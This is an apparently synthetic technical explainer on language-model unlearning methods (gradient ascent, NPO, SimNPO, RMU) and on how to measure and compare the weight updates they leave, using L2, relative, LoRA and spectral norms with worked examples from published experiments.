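# How far unlearning moves a language model's weights, and how to measure it

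## Unlearning methods and the weight difference they leave

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the probability it gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the weights through many small corrections on a huge body of text, some of which the model memorizes. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual targets for removal: personal data that people may ask a company to delete under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, passages from copyrighted books, and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but it usually costs far too much. Most unlearning methods instead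 fine-tune the finished model, which means they briefly continue its training with a different objective.

The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The *original model*, with weights $\theta_0$, is the model just before unlearning, and the *unlearned model*, with weights $\theta_u$, is the model afterwards. A *retrained model* is trained on everything except the forget set. Researchers build one when feasible and use it as the standard for correct forgetting.

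In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim for full removal, where performance on the forget set is as bad as possible, rather than imitation of the retrained model. They expect the two aims to agree in most cases, but the results can differ. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *OpenUnlearning*. One of them, GradDiff, scored 0.97 on a measure of forgetting, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, but its privacy score, which rewards resemblance to the retrained model, fell almost to zero.

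### Five losses

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Most unlearning methods minimize a sum of two losses, one averaged over the forget set $F$ and one over the retain set $R$, and a number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.

Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training backwards, so that the probability of the forget set's answers goes down:

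$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely. Each hundredfold fall in an answer's probability lowers the loss by another 4.6, however improbable the answer already is.

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, lowers the probability of the forget answers while it raises the probability of the retain answers:

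$$L_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) weight the forget and retain terms equally and draw one random retain example for each forget example, but the forget term still has no lower bound.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for fitting models to human preferences, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer and let the forget set supply the rejected ones:

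$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO pushes down each forget answer's probability relative to its probability under the original model, and pushes less as that ratio, $r$, nears zero. For a single answer, NPO's gradient, which sets the direction and strength of each correction, is GA's gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(r^\beta+1)$. At the first step $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins exactly as GA does. With $\beta = 1$, the factor has dropped to 0.18 by the time the answer is ten times less probable than before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO turns into GA. Zhang and colleagues attribute NPO's slower drift away from the original model to this factor.

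SimNPO removes the original model from the formula. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, had noticed that NPO forgot long answers better than short ones, and they blamed the comparison with the original model, which takes no account of how hard each answer is to forget. Their loss uses the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$, instead:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

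This lowers the average probability per token of the forget answers, again more weakly as that probability approaches zero. (The general version has an extra margin, $\gamma$, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero, as here.) Studies disagree about whether the missing anchor does harm. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often diverges from the original model and loses much of its general ability, even with a retain term. Dorna and colleagues, who gave every method 27 tuning trials, ranked SimNPO first and found its general ability intact. Differences in tuning may well explain part of the disagreement.

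Researchers usually add a retain term to NPO and SimNPO, as in GradDiff. A result labelled "NPO" may come from a run with or without this term, and the two versions may move the weights differently.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the interior of the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which hands a vector of activations to the next. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the vector that leaves one chosen layer $\ell$. In the notation of Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the loss is

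$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction chosen once, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. RMU drags the activations on forget text towards a meaningless point and holds the activations on retain text where they were. The later layers then receive a signal unrelated to the text, and Dang and colleagues argue that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token and produces wrong or nonsensical answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a close relative called CUT. It steers by the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" some subject and those for "You are an expert at" it.

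GA, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO normally train every weight in the model, while RMU often trains only a small share of them. Li and colleagues found it enough to update layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. In the hazardous-knowledge experiments in *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) train only one matrix in each of layers 5, 6 and 7. This matrix, down_proj, is the last one in the layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In Zephyr-7B, a model of about seven billion weights often used in unlearning research, the three matrices hold roughly 176 million weights, or 2.4% of the total, and the rest do not change. Even without that restriction, RMU's loss would leave the layers above $\ell$ unchanged, because it depends only on the output of layer $\ell$ and so gives the later layers no gradient.

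### Benchmarks and scores

Maini and colleagues' TOFU benchmark has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors that GPT-4 invented. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

*MUSE* (2024) uses BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books, which the model again first learns through fine-tuning. It tests whether the model can still reproduce the text word for word after unlearning, and whether it can answer questions about it.

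WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has roughly 4,000 four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry. Researchers apply unlearning to off-the-shelf models, which learned whatever they know about these subjects during ordinary training.

The original model $\theta_0$ differs across these set-ups. On TOFU and MUSE, it has just learned the forget set in a short, known fine-tuning run, so producing a retrained model requires only one more such run without the forget set. On WMDP, the knowledge is spread throughout the pretraining data, so producing a true retrained model would require repeating pretraining on filtered text.

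*Extraction strength* measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model, always choosing its most probable next token, reproduces the remainder exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Correct forgetting does not mean zero, since the end of a sentence often follows from its beginning: on TOFU with the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, Chen and colleagues measured 0.064 for the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve such scores on 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that had not, and then checked how the scores held up under compression and further training. Extraction strength came out as the most reliable overall.

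*Utility* is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. TOFU's *model utility* measures the probability of the right answer, the overlap of the generated answer with the right one, and the preference for true over false answers, each on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues combine the nine scores with a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any score is. Chen and colleagues describe their version as a geometric mean, which a single low score reduces far less. With eight scores of 1 and one of 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.08 and the geometric mean is 0.60.

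Any forgetting score must be reported with a utility score, because a broken model also fails to produce the forgotten answers. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU runs on the same Llama model, GA reduced extraction strength to 0.086, close to the retrained model's 0.064, but its utility was 0.199, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model. RMU produced slightly less forgetting, with an extraction strength of 0.105, but kept utility at 0.561. A loss of general ability so large that forgetting scores become meaningless is called *collapse*. In Fan and colleagues' tests on a larger Llama model, GA's utility was 0.00.

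*Multiple-choice accuracy*, the metric for WMDP, is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct letter the highest score. Guessing yields 25%. Li and colleagues used CUT to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. An accuracy near 25% shows that the model does little better than guessing, but not whether the knowledge is gone or just inaccessible. Brief further fine-tuning can bring some of it back.

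### The weight update

All these scores look at what a model does. The *weight update* looks at what happened inside it:

$$\Delta = \theta_u - \theta_0$$

The weight difference $\Delta$ has one entry per weight and can be computed for the whole model or for a single matrix. On TOFU, $\Delta$ excludes the earlier fine-tuning on invented authors, because $\theta_0$, the weights before unlearning, already includes it. Since $\Delta$ has billions of entries, too many to read directly, researchers summarize it with a few numbers.

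For example, if a model's four weights are $\theta_0 = (2, -1, 4, 2)$ before unlearning and $\theta_u = (2.3, -1, 3.6, 2)$ after it, the weight difference is $\Delta = \theta_u - \theta_0 = (0.3, 0, -0.4, 0)$.

The absolute measure is the *update norm*, the ordinary length of this list, which is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. The original weights have length $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 16 + 4} = 5$, so the *relative update norm* is $0.5/5$, or 10%. Dividing the update norm by the square root of the number of weights gives the *RMS change per weight*, a kind of average, which is $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$. Only the list of individual changes shows that two weights moved by more than 0.25 and the other two did not move.

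The cosine compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ is 0.995, so the overall direction of the weights has barely changed. The cosine between $\Delta$ and $\theta_0$ is −0.4, because the largest change moved the largest weight towards zero. Either number could be reported as "the cosine" of this unlearning run.

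Now take a second update, B, that adds 0.25 to every weight of the same original model, and call the first one A.

| Measure | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 0.3, 0, −0.4, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Update norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative update norm | 10% | 10% |
| RMS change per weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weights left unchanged | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Cosine of original and unlearned weights | 0.995 | 0.998 |
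| Cosine of update and original weights | −0.4 | 0.7 |

Updates A and B are equal by every measure of size, but they are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.1. Anyone could produce B without looking at a forget set.

The size of the weight change $\Delta$ does not by itself show how much a model has forgotten. None of the five losses contains $\Delta$. NPO uses the original model's probabilities and RMU uses its activations, and both move the weights only as a by-product. If $\Delta$ is zero, the model has forgotten nothing, but a large $\Delta$ might come from thorough forgetting or from collapse. Chen and colleagues dispute a recent proposal that distance from the original weights makes forgetting last.

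## Absolute distance: the L2 norm of the update

Written out in full, the update norm is

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \dots + \Delta_N^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights counted. Papers also call it the L2 norm, the L2 distance or the displacement. For a single matrix the sum runs over every row and column, and the result goes by the name of Frobenius norm. To combine several matrices, one adds the squares of their norms and takes the root, so two matrices with update norms of 3 and 4 have a joint norm of 5.

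The RMS (root mean square) change averages the squares before taking the root, which is why it equals the norm divided by $\sqrt{N}$:

$$\text{RMS change} = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta_N^2}{N}} = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta\| = \text{RMS change} \times \sqrt{N}$$

The norm depends on both how far a typical weight moved and how many weights the sum covers. If every weight changes by 0.0001, the norm is 3.2 for a model with one billion weights and 10 for a model with ten billion. Unchanged weights add nothing to the sum, so including them lowers the RMS change but not the norm.

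A control experiment by Chen and colleagues can be used to check the formula. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B. With so many random draws, the RMS change is practically equal to the standard deviation. The model has 48 layers with three MLP matrices each, and each matrix measures 5,120 × 13,824, which makes 10.19 billion MLP weights. The square root of that number is about 100,956, so the norm should be 0.002 × 100,956 = 201.9. Chen and colleagues report 201.9, and 403.8 for noise twice as strong. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 on the 805 million MLP weights of Llama-3.2-1B would give a norm of only about 57.

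### Norms on TOFU

Chen and colleagues tested whether the update norm, measured straight after unlearning, predicts how easily the forgotten knowledge comes back. They unlearned models with GA, GradDiff, NPO, RMU and two pruning methods, which set chosen weights to zero. They then attacked each unlearned model with one pass of fine-tuning on the retain set, the forget set or both, and measured how much of the knowledge returned.

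For TOFU, they used two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 1.24 and 3.21 billion weights, and all three sizes of forget set. For WMDP, they used only the computer-security questions, with Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They ran everything in OpenUnlearning, the framework of Dorna and colleagues, and kept its default settings for the unlearning methods with few exceptions. They ran each combination of method, model and forget set only once, with the same random seed throughout, so small differences between two norms are weak evidence of a real difference.

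The table gives their norms and utility scores on TOFU, averaged over the three forget sets. The norms grow with the size of the forget set. Each RMS change is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights in the model. The paper doesn't report RMS changes.

| Method | Norm, 1B model | Norm, 3B model | RMS change, 1B | RMS change, 3B | Utility, 1B | Utility, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
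| GA | 0.875 | 1.363 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.199 | 0.384 |
| GradDiff | 0.569 | 0.937 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.498 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 1.506 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.487 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 1.488 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.561 | 0.664 |

Chen and colleagues call their distance global but do not list the weights it covers. If the distance excludes the token embedding table, the RMS changes would be about 13% higher for the 1B model and 7% higher for the 3B model.

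Every method's update has a larger norm on the 3B model, but much of the difference comes from the number of weights. The larger model has 2.6 times as many, which alone would multiply the norm by 1.61. GA's norm grew by a factor of 1.56 and GradDiff's by 1.65, so the typical weight changed about as much in both models. NPO's norm doubled and RMU's nearly did, so these methods moved the typical weight further in the larger model, by roughly a quarter and a fifth respectively.

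The norms are a poor predictor of damage. On the 3B model, GA moved the weights less than NPO or RMU did, but it reduced utility to 0.384, while the other two left it at 0.66. On the 1B model, GA's norm was only 17% above NPO's, but its utility was less than half of NPO's. All four methods produced models closer to the original than the retrained model is.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, pruning produced update norms around a hundred times those of the fine-tuning methods. They tested Selective Pruning, an earlier method that removes whole MLP neurons, and their own Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which selects individual weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The average norms ranged from 81 to 121 on the 1B model and from 162 to 192 on the 3B model.

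The formula explains the gap, because fine-tuning changes a weight by a tiny fraction of its value, while pruning changes it by its full value. At its standard setting, FRP zeroes 3% of the MLP weights, or 24 million weights in the 1B model, and leaves the rest unchanged. With the 10% forget set, its norm was 111.3, an RMS change of 0.023 per removed weight. GA's RMS change over the whole model was about a thousandth of that.

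The norm need not grow with the square root of the number of pruned weights, because the weights differ in size. When Chen and colleagues raised the pruned share from 0.5% to 10%, a twentyfold increase, the norm rose from 61 to 178, a factor of 2.9. It would have risen by a factor of 4.5 if every pruned weight had changed by the same amount. FRP tends to prune larger weights first, so the later ones add less to the norm.

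### RMU and gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B

On WMDP's security questions with Zephyr-7B, Chen and colleagues report a norm of 4.7 for RMU and 25.7 to 27.5 for GA, NPO and GradDiff. The other methods' norms are more than five times RMU's, but this doesn't show that RMU altered the model more gently, because RMU trained only three matrices. Each measures 4,096 × 14,336, so together they hold 176 million of the model's 7.24 billion weights.

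The norms and test scores in the next table come from Chen and colleagues. The RMS changes are again calculated from the formula and the matrix sizes, assuming that GA, NPO and GradDiff trained the whole model, as they normally do.

| Method | Update norm | Weights trained | RMS change over the whole model | RMS change over the trained weights | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 4.7 | 176 million | 0.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 57.4% |
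| GA | 25.7 | 7.24 billion | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 24.7% |
| NPO | 26.8 | 7.24 billion | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 25.1% |
| GradDiff | 27.5 | 7.24 billion | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 25.5% |

For RMU, the two RMS figures differ by a factor of 6.4, the square root of 7.24 billion over 176 million, because the whole-model average includes seven billion weights that didn't change. Over the weights each method trained, RMU's RMS change was slightly larger than GA's. If RMU had changed every weight in the model by that much, the norm of its update would have been 30, the largest in the table.

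Both RMS figures are correct. The low one measures the change across the whole model, and the high one measures the change within the three matrices. A lower whole-model figure for RMU than for GA does not show that RMU makes smaller changes to the weights it updates.

The other three norms come from runs in which the model collapsed. Each method lowered the MMLU score from 58.6% to about 25%, the level of guessing, and the score on the security questions to about 24.5%, which is also no better than guessing. RMU, by contrast, lowered the security score from 44.6% to 27.0% and lost only about one point on MMLU. GA's norm of 25.7 might well have been smaller if the run had stopped before the model collapsed, but these experiments do not show how much smaller.

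RMU runs differ in which weights they train. *KUDA* (2026) describes RMU as updating only some of the parameters, but in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) RMU could update all parameters on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The layer at which RMU steers also affects which weights can change. Dorna and colleagues tried layers 6, 11 and 16 when they tuned RMU on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. With steering at layer 6, the ten layers above it get no gradient, so their weights cannot change. If each trained weight changed by the same amount in both cases, the norm over all the layers would be 39% smaller with steering at layer 6 than at layer 16.

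Chen and colleagues mention the restriction to three matrices only for WMDP. If it also applied on TOFU, RMU's RMS changes there may understate how far the updated weights moved, because they divide by the size of the whole model.

### Which norms one can compare

Two update norms are directly comparable if both runs started from the same original model and both norms cover the same weights. The factor $\sqrt{N}$ is then the same for both, so a norm twice as large means an RMS change twice as large. If the methods trained different parts of the same model, the whole-model norms still give the distance of each unlearned model from $\theta_0$, but calculating the RMS change in the trained weights also requires the number of weights each method trained.

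The L2 norm is much less reliable for comparing different models, even after dividing by $\sqrt{N}$, because models store their weights at different scales. In Chen and colleagues' pruning results, zeroing 3% of the MLP weights removed 24 million weights from Llama-3.2-1B and 169 million from Zephyr-7B, yet the norm was 111.3 on Llama and only 49.9 on Zephyr. Per removed weight, that is about 0.023 on Llama and 0.004 on Zephyr. Zephyr's weights must be several times smaller, so a change of 0.0003 is much larger relative to them.

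RMU's results on the two WMDP models also show that a larger norm doesn't always mean more forgetting across models. The norm of its update was 4.7 on Zephyr-7B and 26.3 on Qwen2.5-14B. The three matrices it trains are only slightly larger in Qwen, so the RMS change over the trained weights was about five times as large there. Yet RMU caused less forgetting in Qwen, where it lowered the security score only from 58.3% to 47.9%.

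### LoRA updates

Many developers unlearn with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the weight update as

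$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta W\| = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\|BA\|$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which they varied from 16 to 128, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that the developer fixes in advance. (These are not the $r$ in NPO's gradient or the $\alpha$ in RMU's loss.) After training, they add $\Delta W$ to $W_0$, which gives an ordinary matrix whose update norm can be compared with that of full fine-tuning.

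The norm of the product $BA$ is not the norm of the two thin matrices. Suppose that $B$ is the column (0.3, 0.4), $A$ is the row (0.6, 0.8) and the factor $\alpha/r$ is 1. The update is then

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its norm is 0.5. Multiplying $A$ by 10 and dividing $B$ by 10 leaves this update exactly as it was, but the joint length of the four numbers in $A$ and $B$ jumps from 1.1 to 10. A norm taken over the LoRA weights themselves is therefore meaningless as a distance from the original model.

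For large matrices, one can avoid building the full product by using the identity

$$\|BA\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big[(B^\top B)(AA^\top)\big]$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Both brackets are small matrices with $r$ rows and $r$ columns.

The RMS change for a LoRA update should count every weight in the matrix, because the product $BA$ generally changes all of them. LoRA trains only $r(d+k)$ numbers per matrix, as *LUNE* (2025) notes. At rank 32, that would be about 590,000 numbers for one of Zephyr's 4,096 × 14,336 matrices, or 1% of its 58.7 million weights. Dividing the norm by the square root of 590,000 instead of 58.7 million would make the RMS change ten times too large.

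The factor $\alpha/r$ varies between papers and even between methods in one paper. *LUNE* leaves it out of the formula, which is correct only if the factor is 1 or the thin matrices already include it. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), the LoRA methods ELM and RR both use $\alpha = 16$, but ELM has rank 64 and RR has rank 16, so the same product $BA$ would give RR an update four times as long as ELM's. RMU, in the same study, trains layers 5 to 7 directly, so it has no such factor.

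Abitante and colleagues see the factor as a control on magnitude because raising $\alpha$ scales the update up in proportion. This holds for fixed $A$ and $B$, but $\alpha$ also affects the loss and the gradients during training, so two runs with different settings end up with different matrices, and doubling $\alpha$ need not double the final norm. They also train LoRA with learning rates around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ for full fine-tuning, and expect larger updates as a result. This is plausible, but a learning rate for $A$ and $B$ does not translate directly into a distance from $W_0$, so one has to compute that distance using the merged weights.

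### Norms by layer and the spectral norm

Some papers report a norm for each layer instead of one for the whole model. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at rank 32 and $\alpha = 16$ to unlearn harmful content from three models that accept both text and images. They computed the norm of each matrix's update, including the factor of 0.5, and added up the norms within each layer. This sum is larger than the joint norm. For example, four matrices with norms of 1 add up to 4, but their joint norm is 2. The sums are therefore not comparable with the norms from Chen and colleagues, but they still show which layers moved most, as long as each layer has the same number of LoRA matrices.

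Layers 24 to 31, the last eight, received the largest updates. Unlearning from text and unlearning from images gave similar layer-by-layer profiles, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71, but different behaviour. In LLaVA, text unlearning cut the rate of harmful answers to image prompts to 0.4%, while image unlearning left a rate of 13.9% on text prompts. Balaji and colleagues conclude that which layers change cannot explain the difference. However, a correlation does not measure overall size, so one update could have been much larger than the other with the same profile.

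Two other papers also find larger changes in later layers. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) plots the relative L2 distance in each layer for NPO and two other methods, and all three tend to follow this pattern. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports changes that grow with depth. RMU is an exception because it changes only layers 5 to 7. A norm over the whole model would hide this difference between methods.

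The update norm also ignores how the entries of a matrix work together. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, make this objection to training rules that adjust each weight separately. They prefer to measure a matrix by its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any input vector:

$$\|W\|_2 = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|}$$

If we measure inputs and outputs by RMS size instead of length, the largest factor by which a matrix can scale an input is its spectral norm times $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}/d_{\mathrm{out}}}$, where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the numbers of columns and rows. Choi and colleagues argue that measuring by RMS size suits language models, which rescale their activations to a standard RMS size before each block of matrices. They use the spectral norm to shape each training step, but it applies equally well to a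 finished update.

The L2 norm of an update can be much larger than its spectral norm. Take an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with an L2 norm of 1. If its effect is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the spectral norm is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the matrix's output changes little for any input. If the whole update acts in a single direction, the spectral norm is 1. A LoRA update of rank 32 can act in at most 32 directions, so its spectral norm is at least $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. For some inputs, it therefore changes the output at least eleven times as much as the evenly spread update does for any input of the same size.

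## Relative size: the update compared with what?

An update norm of 1.3 could be a large change or a tiny one, depending on how large the weights were to begin with. The relative update norm takes this into account:

$$\text{relative update norm} = \frac{\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|}{\|\theta_0\|}$$

Both norms contain the factor $\sqrt{N}$, which cancels in the ratio. The ratio equals the RMS change per weight divided by the RMS size of the original weights, so having more weights does not by itself make it larger.

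Chen and colleagues report only absolute norms, but one of their pruning tests gives an upper bound on the relative norms. They set the largest 3% of the MLP weights in Llama-3.2-1B to zero, which gave an update norm of 236.4. This equals the norm of the deleted weights, so the norm of the whole model must be larger. On TOFU's 10% forget set, GA reduced the model's utility to zero with an update norm of 1.31, which is less than 0.6% of the model's norm.

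Dividing by the original weights matters most when one compares different models. GA's RMS change was about eight times as large on Zephyr-7B as in this Llama run, but Zephyr's weights are also smaller. Measured against the weights that FRP pruned in each model, GA's change was roughly 8% on Zephyr and 0.16% on Llama, a gap of nearly fifty times. (This is only a rough guide, since the pruned weights are not typical of the whole model.)

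### One ratio or an average of ratios

A study can report one ratio for the whole model, a separate ratio for each matrix, or the average of those ratios. The whole-model ratio and the average can rank two methods in opposite orders.

Suppose a model has only two matrices, P with a norm of 40 and Q with a norm of 10. Ratios like this are common. In Llama-3.2-1B, an MLP matrix has 16 times as many weights as the key matrix in the same layer, so its norm is four times as large if the weights have similar magnitudes.

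| | Original norm | Update by method X | Update by method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix P | 40 | 0.8 (2%) | 0.4 (1%) |
| Matrix Q | 10 | 0.1 (1%) | 0.5 (5%) |
| Global ratio | 41.2 | 0.81 (2.0%) | 0.64 (1.6%) |
| Average of the two ratios | | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Method X made the larger change by the global ratio, but method Y's change was twice as large by the average. If $r_i$ is the ratio for matrix $W_i$, the two variants are related by

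$$(\text{global ratio})^2 = \sum_i \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\|\theta_0\|^2}\, r_i^2$$

P accounts for 94% of the model's squared norm, so the global ratio mostly reflects P. The plain average counts both matrices equally.

Small vectors, such as biases, can inflate the average because their values may be close to zero. If method X also moved a bias vector with a norm of 0.1 by 0.05, that vector's ratio would be 50%, and the average for X would jump from 1.5% to 18%. The global ratio would barely change. An average of ratios is therefore hard to interpret unless the study lists which matrices and vectors it includes.

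### Relative change by block: REPO, NPO and DPO

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* reports relative L2 distances by layer from an experiment on toxic text. The experiment used 24,576 prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences, each paired with a harmless and a toxic continuation. The paper's method, REPO, attaches a small classifier to the last transformer block (one layer of the model, including its attention and MLP parts). The classifier learns to tell from the activations whether a token belongs to a toxic continuation, while the model learns to make the activations from toxic and harmless continuations indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to those of the original model.

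The study compared REPO with NPO and with DPO, the preference method from which NPO derives. The researchers trained all the weights of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium but used LoRA for Gemma 2B. For each transformer block, they plotted the "average relative L2 distance" between the unlearned and original weights. REPO moved the weights substantially further than NPO and DPO did, especially from the middle of the network to the end, and it also resisted relearning better.

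The text gives no values for the plot and does not name the model. It also does not define the average, which might cover only the matrices in a block or the vectors as well. In GPT-2, each block contains several bias vectors, so this choice could affect the result.

The researchers attribute REPO's larger updates to the pressure it puts on the activations of the last block. But REPO's learning rate was also higher than NPO's, by a factor of two on GPT-2 Small, five on GPT-2 Medium and ten on Gemma 2B, and both methods ran for the same number of epochs. A higher learning rate normally produces a larger update, so it may explain much of the gap. Running NPO at REPO's learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

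"Substantially larger" also compares REPO only with NPO and DPO. The researchers looked separately at the 2,000 MLP neurons most closely aligned with a direction that marks toxic text. For all three methods, the cosine between each neuron's weights before and after unlearning stayed very close to 1, but the neurons' activations shifted much more under REPO than under the other two. Small relative changes in the weights can add up to a visible change in what a layer computes.

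### Rescaling the weights without changing the model

Some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour. Most current language models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by its RMS size. If this step comes directly after a matrix $W$, then for any positive number $c$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(cWx) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wx)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One could double $W$ in both the original and the unlearned model, and neither would behave differently. The update norm for this matrix would double, while its relative norm would stay the same.

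The relative norm has this advantage only if both models are rescaled in the same way. Doubling $W$ in only the unlearned model would add a relative change of about 100% without affecting any output.

In most transformers, however, normalization does not come directly after a matrix. Choi and colleagues write the standard block as

$$H = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)), \qquad X' = H + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H))$$

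Here $X$ is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks. Each block normalizes its input, passes it through its matrices and adds the result to the sum. Doubling $W_O$, the last matrix of the attention part, doubles the attention output but not $X$. This changes the direction of the new sum, which the next normalization cannot undo. The simple symmetry therefore fails for $W_O$ and for the last MLP matrix. It does hold for some matrices in other designs. Qwen3 normalizes the queries and keys inside the attention part, so one can rescale the matrices that produce them. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each part before adding it to the sum, so one can also rescale $W_O$ and the last MLP matrix.

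Standard blocks still allow rescalings that involve several matrices at once:

- Attention outputs are proportional to both the value matrix $W_V$ and $W_O$, so one can multiply $W_V$ by $c$ and divide $W_O$ by $c$.
- Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so the query and key matrices allow the same trade.
- One can multiply every matrix that writes to the running sum by $c$, including the token embedding table, because each later normalization removes the factor. In Llama-3.2-1B, the embedding table also produces the final output, so one would have to divide the scale factors of the last normalization by $c$ as well.

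GPT-2's two MLP matrices do not allow such a trade, because doubling the input to the activation function between them does not double its output.

These trades can change the global ratio. Suppose $W_V$ and $W_O$ both have a norm of 10, and unlearning changes them by 0.5 and 0.1. The joint update norm is 0.51 and the global ratio is 3.6%. Now multiply $W_V$ by 4 and divide $W_O$ by 4, in both the original and the unlearned model. The update norm rises to 2.0 and the global ratio to 5.0%, although both models behave as before. The separate ratios stay at 5% and 1%, so their average stays at 3%.

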